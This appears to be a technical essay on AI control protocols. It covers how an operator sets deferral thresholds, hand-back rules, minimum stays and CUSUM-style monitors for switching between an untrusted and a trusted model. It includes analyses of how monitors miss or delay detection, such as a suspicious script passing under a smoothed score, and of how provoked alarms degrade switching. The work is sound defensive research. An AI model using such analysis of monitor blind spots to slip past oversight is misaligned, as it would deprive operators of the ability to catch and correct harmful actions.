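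If ω2 is four times ω1 and the controller retries as often as the network allows, the attacker can block up to 20% of communication attempts without making the machine unstable. The guarantee can be much weaker in practice. For one unstable machine, De Persis and Tesi could guarantee stability only if disruptions took up less than about 3% of the time. With retries every 0.1 seconds, even momentary disruptions would have to be at least 3.1 seconds apart on average. A different controller raised this 3% limit to about 10%.

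In a simulation, the machine remained under control even though it was disrupted about 42% of the time. De Persis and Tesi take this as a sign that their bound is cautious, and it probably is. But the simulation generated the disruptions at random, so it does not show that the machine could withstand the same amount of disruption if it came at the worst possible times.

*Networked control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2016) later extended the approach to nonlinear systems. *Resilient control under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2016) extended it to controllers designed to tolerate as much disruption as possible.

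### When hand-overs are the disruption

Suppose the untrusted model makes good progress on the billing job, while the trusted model is safe but not capable enough for it, so the work slowly gets worse under the trusted model. A forced hand-over then resembles a blocked network. If the measure shrinks by 5% per step under the untrusted model and grows by 1% per step under the trusted one, the work improves overall as long as the trusted model runs for less than about 84% of the steps, ignoring losses at the switches.

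The mathematics of network attacks also applies here, but the limits on disruption are harder to enforce. Network engineers can reduce how often attacks succeed by making a channel harder to block. An operator could cap forced hand-overs only by ignoring some alarms, which would leave a suspected model in control.

The operator still decides when to hand control back to the untrusted model. Each hand-over to the trusted model after the first requires an earlier hand-back, so a job that starts with the untrusted model can have at most one more hand-over than hand-backs. Limiting hand-backs therefore limits all switching without delaying any hand-over.

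### The conflict between minimum stays

Earlier dwell-time conditions set a minimum stay for both models. This prevents rapid oscillation when applied to the trusted model, but it delays intervention when applied to the untrusted one. If each stay has to last at least 28 steps and the monitor raises an alarm on the first action after control returns to the untrusted model, that model would keep control for that action and 27 more. A worst-case analysis has to assume that the most harmful action falls within those 28 steps. A minimum stay for the untrusted model would also break the Simplex safety proof, which requires the decision module to be able to block any action.

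A minimum stay for the trusted model alone can still guarantee stability if both models are stable. Consider one full cycle:

1. The trusted model stays for D steps and shrinks the measure to at most e^(−λD) times its starting value.
2. The hand-back multiplies it by at most μ.
3. The untrusted model stays for any length of time, during which the measure does not grow.
4. The hand-over multiplies it by at most μ again.

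The measure falls over the cycle if μ²e^(−λD) is less than 1, so D must be greater than 2 ln μ / λ. This is twice the earlier bound because one stay has to make up for two switches. With a jump factor of 4 and a decay of 5% per step, the trusted model would need to stay in control for 55 steps instead of 28, but control could switch back to it from the untrusted model at any time.

The exact requirement for A0 and A1 is smaller. If only the fallback, A0, has a minimum stay, that minimum must be six steps instead of five, because the state still grows when five steps of A0 alternate with single steps of A1. With six steps, every cycle reduces the distance from the target to at most 0.79 times its value at the start of the cycle, however long A1 runs.

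If the untrusted model makes the work worse, the operator also needs to limit how long it can stay in charge. This limit doesn't delay intervention either, because it only makes some hand-overs happen earlier.

Besides influencing when switches happen, the untrusted model shapes the state that the trusted model inherits. The guarantee therefore needs a jump factor that holds for the worst state the untrusted model could leave behind. A jump factor averaged over ordinary hand-overs could be far too low.

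### A guarantee that doesn't depend on timing

Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, avoid this dependence by comparing the two controllers' commands at each step. If the commands differ by at least a threshold M, the fallback takes over for a fixed number of steps. The learned controller has no minimum time in control.

Whenever the learned controller acts, its command is the fallback's command plus a change smaller than M. The system therefore behaves as if the fallback were always in control, but with small changes added to its commands. A stable linear controller can tolerate such limited changes whenever they occur. Lu and Mo prove that the long-run average cost therefore stays bounded even if the learned controller would be unstable alone, and that the bound is the same for any learned controller.

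Part of the bound on the cost grows with M², but a small M causes needless hand-overs when the learned controller is good. With normally distributed noise, the performance lost to these hand-overs shrinks faster than exponentially as M rises, provided that each fallback period is long enough.

The proof requires a measure of how different two actions are, and small differences must have small effects. The second requirement is reasonable for a motor's force, but it can fail for code, where changing one character can make a script delete a database.

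### The price of limiting only hand-backs

With a minimum stay only for the trusted model, every alarm costs the operator a long period with the weaker model, whether or not the alarm was justified. Suppose the trusted model stays for 55 steps after each alarm and each action by the untrusted model has a fixed chance of causing a false one. In a long job, the untrusted model would do the following share of the work:

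| Chance of a false alarm per action | Untrusted model's share of steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 100% | 0% |

The fixed chance is an assumption about timing. If someone or something can provoke alarms, the worst case is the last row, where every attempt to hand control back fails immediately. A 300-step job would have six hand-overs, and the trusted model would do all the work. The result could be worse than using the trusted model from the start, because each attempted hand-back might disrupt its work.

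The argument for accepting this loss of performance is that the operator can still intervene at any time. Guaranteeing the untrusted model a minimum time in control would protect performance but limit the operator's ability to intervene. Delaying the return of control to the untrusted model is the better choice if exposing a customer record is permanent and a slow migration is only temporary.

This argument depends on the trusted model being safe to leave in charge for long periods. The artificial pancreas's backup, which turns off the insulin pump, is not safe to leave on for that long. There, an alarm that keeps the backup in charge can itself cause harm, so the operator would need a third option, such as a person who can take over.

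Frequent false alarms could also persuade operators to abandon the rule, as most network operators did with route flap damping.

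## How should deferral thresholds and minimum stays be set?

The deferral threshold determines how often false alarms occur, and the hand-back rule determines how much work the trusted model does after each one. Operators need to choose them together, because settings that work well on ordinary steps can fail when the job changes.

### An example with noisy scores

Suppose an honest model's suspicion scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This scale differs from the 0-to-1 scale in the billing job. If the deferral threshold is 2.33, about one score in 100 is above it by chance, which causes about one false hand-over per 100 steps.

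The job then reaches a harmless stretch that looks suspicious, such as a long series of routine permission changes. The mean score rises to 2.33, and half the scores are now above the threshold. If the latest score alone determines the mode, control switches whenever two successive scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which is about 50 times per 100 steps.

The operator could instead require several low scores in a row before a hand-back. If each score has a probability p of being low enough, the average wait for n in a row is (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ) steps. For a hand-back level of 1.0, p is 0.841 on ordinary steps and 0.092 in the harmless stretch.

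| Hand-back rule | Average trusted stay, ordinary steps | Average trusted stay, harmless stretch | Switches per 100 steps in the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score below 2.33 | 1.0 | 2 | 50 |
| One score below 1.0 | 1.2 | 11 | 16 |
| Two in a row below 1.0 | 2.6 | 130 | 1.5 |
| Three in a row below 1.0 | 4.3 | 1,420 | 0.1 |
| Five in a row below 1.0 | 8.7 | 169,000 | almost none |

Requiring five in a row stops the chattering, but the weaker model then does almost the whole stretch instead of half of it. On ordinary steps, the rule returns control to the untrusted model after about 8.7 steps, so the untrusted model still does about 92% of the work. Five may also be more than necessary. Requiring three would avoid an early hand-back about 97% of the time in a harmless stretch of 50 steps, and would halve the weaker model's stay after an ordinary false alarm.

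In practice, successive scores are rarely independent. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between successive scores from a monitor that checks language-model text for false statements. When scores are this correlated, five low ones in a row are not much better evidence than one.

### What evidence should return control?

The example also assumes that the mean score is the same whichever model is acting, but in the billing job the score fell as soon as the trusted model took over.

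Suppose the trusted model's scores average 0 even during the harmless stretch. The rule of five then returns control to the untrusted model after 8.7 steps, and the untrusted model loses it again about two steps later. Control switches about 19 times per 100 steps because the low scores describe the trusted model rather than the untrusted one.

A monitor's scores may not mean the same thing for the trusted model as for the untrusted one. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one language model and applied it to another model doing the same task. The monitor ranked a failed run above a healthy one only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, and raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked them correctly 88.5% of the time. A monitor calibrated only on the untrusted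 model could therefore raise false alarms during the trusted model's healthy runs and keep the trusted model in charge unnecessarily.

Operators could base the hand-back on the state of the task instead. In the billing job, control might return once the permissions work is complete, the tests pass and no file is half-edited. This evidence doesn't depend on which model produced the state, and the hand-back comes at a convenient point. Luo and colleagues' driving planner used similar evidence. But a finished task shows only that the situation that triggered the alarm has passed. If the alarm came from a problem with the model, it may reappear in the next task.

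A more direct test is to keep asking the untrusted model for its next step and to score each proposal without running it. In the harmless stretch, the proposals would keep the high mean of 2.33, so the rule of five would work as the table shows. But the operator has to pay for both models, and each proposal responds to a state that the trusted model created, so a series of acceptable single steps is limited evidence about a plan that the untrusted model would carry out itself.

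An operator with a good simulator can test several steps together. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule, which is to simulate the untrusted controller for a fixed time and give it control if nothing unsafe happens. This can fail if the simulation ends in a state that is safe but not recoverable. Requiring every simulated state to be recoverable fixes the problem, but can rule out some safe uses of the untrusted controller.

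Miller and colleagues trained a switching rule to use the untrusted controller as much as safety allowed. In most of their aircraft tests, the rule used that controller significantly more than existing methods did. They also prove that, when the system's full state is known, the best safe rule needs only the current state. In a coding job, the full state is rarely known. Running a script on a copy of a billing system would show the script's effects only if the copied data and permissions behaved like the real ones.

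A human reviewer can use evidence that the monitor and tests lack, such as knowledge that the company ordered the permission changes. Human review is therefore the only one of these methods that could reliably return control during the harmless stretch. But if the threshold stayed at 2.33, the next score would have a 50% chance of triggering another hand-over. Restoring the usual false-alarm rate would require a threshold of 4.66 for the rest of the stretch, which would make the monitor less sensitive to real trouble. Review also takes time, so operators would probably reserve it for repeated or serious alarms.

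### Why switching costs produce two thresholds

Two thresholds make sense even with perfect information if switching is expensive. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studies a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product changes unpredictably.

Suppose producing each unit costs $10 a year, entering costs $20 per unit of capacity and leaving costs $10. At 5% interest, the entry cost is equivalent to $1 a year and the exit cost to $0.50. Based on these costs alone, the firm should enter when the price rises above $11 and leave when it falls below $9.50. Dixit showed that the best thresholds are even further apart, because the price might fall soon after the firm pays to enter or recover soon after it pays to leave. The gap was significant even when the switching costs were small.

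Handing control back to the untrusted model is like a firm entering a market, with the model's advantage over the trusted one corresponding to the market price. The switch is worthwhile only if that advantage is likely to last long enough to make up for the loss from switching. When the advantage is between the thresholds, the best choice is to keep whichever model is in control.

A monitor also can't see directly whether anything is wrong. *Two switching multiple disorder problems for Brownian motions* (Gapeev, 2010) analysed a hidden condition that repeatedly starts and stops while an observer sees only a noisy signal. Each wrong announcement carries a fixed penalty, and every moment of delay in noticing a change adds to the penalty. Under the best rule, the observer announces that the condition has started when its probability rises to an upper threshold, and that it has ended when the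 probability falls to a lower one.

If wrong announcements carried no penalty, the two thresholds in Gapeev's problem would meet at 50%, because the observer could always announce whichever state was more likely. Unequal penalties for delay would move that point, to 10% if a step of undetected trouble were penalized nine times as heavily as a step of needless caution. A company could use this calculation only after converting its suspicion scores to probabilities, since a score of 0.6 need not mean a 60% chance of trouble.

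However, applying a switching penalty equally in both directions can be dangerous. It would raise the hand-over threshold as well as lower the hand-back threshold, so a large penalty could delay intervention. If the harm could be permanent, the company should create the gap between the thresholds by lowering only the hand-back threshold. Luo and colleagues' penalty for repeated switching works this way. It is zero for the first switch and then rises in proportion to the number already made, so each further return to the learned controller needs a larger expected benefit.

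### Switching between untrusted advice and a robust algorithm

*Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) studies the trade-off between using good advice and limiting the harm from bad advice. At each step, a decision-maker incurs one penalty for the decision and another for how far it differs from the last one. An untrusted source, such as a neural network, suggests each decision. The robust alternative ignores the advice and takes whichever decision has the lowest penalty at that moment.

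Their algorithm, Adaptive Online Switching (AOS), keeps a running total of what each option costs, including the one it isn't using. It first adjusts the advice slightly to avoid decisions with very high immediate costs. Two settings, δ and γ, control how much it relies on the advice:

1. While following the advice, AOS calculates the extra cost of one robust step, including moving to the robust decision and back. It switches when this is less than δ times the total cost of the advice since the last return.
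2. While following the robust alternative, AOS calculates what the advice would have cost over the same steps. It returns when the robust total exceeds 1 + δ times that amount, plus γ times the cost of the advice since the round began. It also adjusts for any change in the cost of moving back.

Suppose δ is 0.1, γ is 0.05, the advice and the robust alternative cost the same at the current step, and switching to the alternative and back costs 3. AOS follows the advice until the advice has cost more than 30, because 10% of 30 covers the cost of switching both ways. If the advice would have cost another 20 after the switch, AOS returns to it once the robust alternative has cost more than 24.5, which is 1.1 × 20 plus 0.05 × (30 + 20).

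With perfect advice, AOS costs at most 1 + δ + γ times the lowest possible total. If the advice is useless, the cost is still bounded, provided δ is not too small. The bound depends on α, the least that a decision's cost rises for each unit of distance from the best decision at that step. Its leading part is

(12/γ) × (2 / (α + δ(1 + α)))^(2/(αδ))

This guarantee can be very weak. If α and δ are both 0.5 and γ is 0.1, AOS costs at most 1.6 times the minimum when the advice is perfect, but the leading part of its worst-case bound is about 5,000. The robust alternative alone would never cost more than four times the minimum. The 5,000 figure is rough because the formula is accurate only for small values of α, δ and γ. However, Rutten and colleagues prove that some exponential trade-off is unavoidable for deterministic algorithms. If δ stays at 0.5 but α is 0.2, AOS has no worst-case guarantee.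 In nearly all such cases, no other deterministic algorithm could have one while staying equally close to perfect advice.

Under mild conditions, a memoryless algorithm, which uses only its last decision, the current advice and the current costs, cannot both limit the worst case and make good use of perfect advice. If α is 0.01, such an algorithm would incur at least about 3.5 times the minimum cost even with perfect advice. Miller and colleagues' rule needs no memory because it uses the full state and how each controller will change it, whereas AOS has to assess the advice from its past performance.

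Rutten and colleagues tested AOS on a simulated power grid with a wind turbine and six generators that were expensive to turn on and off. The robust alternative kept changing generators to match demand, while a neural network used forecasts to avoid needless changes. With accurate forecasts and a small δ, AOS nearly matched the network. With very noisy forecasts, it did at least as well as the robust alternative, even with δ at 0.01. But when the forecasts were consistently wrong by about 1 megawatt, AOS with δ at 0.01 relied too much on the network and cost much more than the robust alternative. Setting δ to 0.1 removed most of that extra cost while keeping most of the benefit of good forecasts.

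AOS's hand-back rule suits language models better than its hand-over rule. Under the hand-over rule, AOS abandons the advice only once the accumulated cost would justify a detour, but a script that exposes customer records may do all its damage in one step. The hand-back rule is useful because AOS keeps evaluating the untrusted source while something else is in control. In the billing job, this would mean scoring the untrusted model's proposals, though the scores would only be a substitute for the true cost of actions that never ran.

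### False alarms and detection delay

Before setting the hand-over threshold, an operator also has to decide whether the monitor should react to each score separately or combine several. A fair comparison requires every method to have the same false-alarm rate. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) therefore recalculates the alarm limits for several versions of a factory monitoring chart, so that all have the same average time between false alarms, before comparing how quickly they detect a real change.

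The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total of scores. At each step, it adds the new score, subtracts a fixed amount k, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k keeps the total low while scores average 0, but a lasting rise in the scores makes it climb. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the rise that the operator most wants to detect. For that size of rise, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay.

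With k set to 0.5 and h to 2.85, a CUSUM raises about one false alarm per 100 steps in the earlier example. The table shows the average number of steps until an alarm for this CUSUM, a single threshold, and a rule that requires two high scores in a row.

| Mean score | One score above 2.33 | Two in a row above 1.26 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
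| 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM nearly halves the detection delay for small, lasting changes, but the single threshold is faster for large ones. Requiring two high scores always lets at least one suspicious action through.

Smoothing replaces each score with an average that gives recent scores more weight. In the billing job, suppose the smoothed score is 0.25 before step 41 and the newest score gets 20% of the weight. The untrusted model's script, which scored 0.72, would raise the smoothed score only to 0.34, below the deferral threshold of 0.6, so the script would run. A hand-over would require seven actions in a row with that score.

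*Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) reports that, in tests on normally distributed data, an adaptive CUSUM was best for a shift of 0.1, smoothing for shifts of 0.3 to 1.0, and a test of the latest observation for a shift of 1.5. When 6% of the data came from a wider distribution, smoothing raised many more false alarms than the other methods. Language-model scores may also contain occasional extreme values, so settings calculated for normal data may not give the intended false-alarm rate.

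Hospitals often delay alarms so that brief changes don't trigger them. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second delay reduced false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay reduced alarms by 67%. A short delay is reasonable if a patient's reading often recovers by itself and a few seconds do no harm. In an AI system, it is safer to delay returning control to the untrusted model than to delay switching to the trusted one.

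### Detection delay in language-model monitors

Itkin compared detection methods on 2,700 passages written by language models, of which 943 contained unsupported statements. The methods were meant to raise an alarm soon after the first unsupported statement began. The table shows their results at one false alarm per 100 supported tokens (words or parts of words).

| Monitor | Average delay when it caught the error | Errors caught |
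|---|---|---|
| Linear score, single threshold | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, single threshold | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, single threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network with CUSUM was fastest, but it also missed the most errors. If each missed error counts as a delay lasting until the end of the passage, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the gain in speed came from replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one, which saved 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score saved only 4.5 more. An operator with a poor monitor should therefore improve its scores before adjusting how it combines them.

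Itkin also estimates the shortest possible detection delay as ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D measures how much the monitor's inputs change when an error begins. For γ = 100 and D = 3.5, this gives 1.3 tokens. That figure is a rough guide to how much monitors could improve, because the formula becomes exact only when false alarms are very rare. For example, when the mean of normally distributed scores rises by one standard deviation and γ = 100, the formula gives 9.2 steps, but a CUSUM detector takes only about 6.

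A monitor that accumulates evidence also needs time to detect a failure. Dubey deliberately introduced failures into agent runs and compared a monitor that used CUSUM with a simpler one that judged each step separately. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler monitor's when the run ended within three steps of the failure starting, and 40 points higher when at least nine steps remained. The monitors also scored each step differently, so CUSUM may not explain the whole gap. In another collection of failed agent runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure starting, and neither monitor detected any of those failures.

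An operator could run a single threshold for severe actions alongside a CUSUM for gradual changes. Their false alarms would add up, so each would need to be limited to about one per 200 steps to keep the total near one per 100.

### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

A monitor can detect failures well and still make the system worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested monitors for simulated robot arms by restoring saved states and comparing what happened with and without an intervention. For interventions that stop and restart a task, they derived the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor still saves time. In simplified form, it is

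(p / (1 − p)) × (average saving per failure / cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that would fail and the saving counts undetected failures as zero. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only about 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One monitor set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% cost more than never intervening.

Suppose 1% of billing jobs contain real trouble, catching it saves 500 steps of work, and a false hand-over wastes 10. The formula then gives a limit of about 0.5 false hand-overs per honest job. With 300 actions in a job, this is about 0.17% per action, which requires a threshold of 2.93 in the normal-score example. A threshold of 2.33 would cause about three false hand-overs per job, six times the limit. If catching trouble saved 5,000 steps instead, the company could accept about five per job and lower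 the threshold to 2.12.

This is only the break-even point, and the best rate would normally be lower. The calculation for robots included time and restarts, so a company using it for AI monitoring would also have to account for harm that no restart can undo. The company may not know how severe that harm would be or how often serious trouble occurs, but it can still use the formula to work out what an existing threshold implies about both.

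### The order in which to choose the settings

Some settings depend on others, so an operator should choose them in the following order:

1. **The response to an alarm.** The operator should first establish which parts of the job the trusted model can safely take over. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that 14 of 66 failed robot runs had a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery raised this to 34, but in other tests the same recovery made success less likely. A better threshold cannot fix an unsuitable response.
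2. **The deferral threshold.** This depends on the cost of missed trouble and of false alarms. The untrusted model should have no minimum stay, because that would delay intervention.
3. **The hand-back evidence.** The best combination is probably a safe stopping point in the task and several acceptable proposals from the untrusted model, with human review after serious alarms.
4. **The hand-back level.** This has to allow for noise, and it must be low enough that the untrusted model's usual overshoot doesn't trigger another hand-over.
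5. **The trusted model's minimum stay.** It should last long enough to repair the loss from both switches. The evidence rule can make the stay longer, but not shorter.
6. **A limit on hand-backs.** Once a job reaches the limit, the trusted model keeps control or a person decides what to do.

The limit on hand-backs shows why the order matters. Suppose the company allows three hand-backs in a 300-step job and uses the rule of five from the first example. With a threshold of 2.33, nearly 30% of honest jobs would have a fourth hand-over and lose the untrusted model for the remaining steps, compared with fewer than 0.2% at a threshold of 2.93.

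The operator should then test all the settings together and adjust them if necessary. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) does this for business process alarms that fire only after several high predictions in a row. It tunes the threshold and the required number of predictions together, because a longer wait may work best with a lower threshold.

Old logs can show how often a new threshold would have triggered the first hand-over, but not what would have happened afterwards, because the other model would have changed the rest of the job. Testing what happens after a hand-over requires copying half-finished jobs and continuing each copy under a different rule.

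For each step, the log should record the mode, the raw score, the model that produced the scored action, the current settings, and the untrusted model's unexecuted proposals with their scores. For each switch, it should record the reason, the number of failing tests before and after, any unfinished edits, and how many steps the incoming model spent catching up. Reviewers should later mark whether each alarm was justified. They should also check a sample of steps that raised no alarm, because missed problems would otherwise go uncounted.
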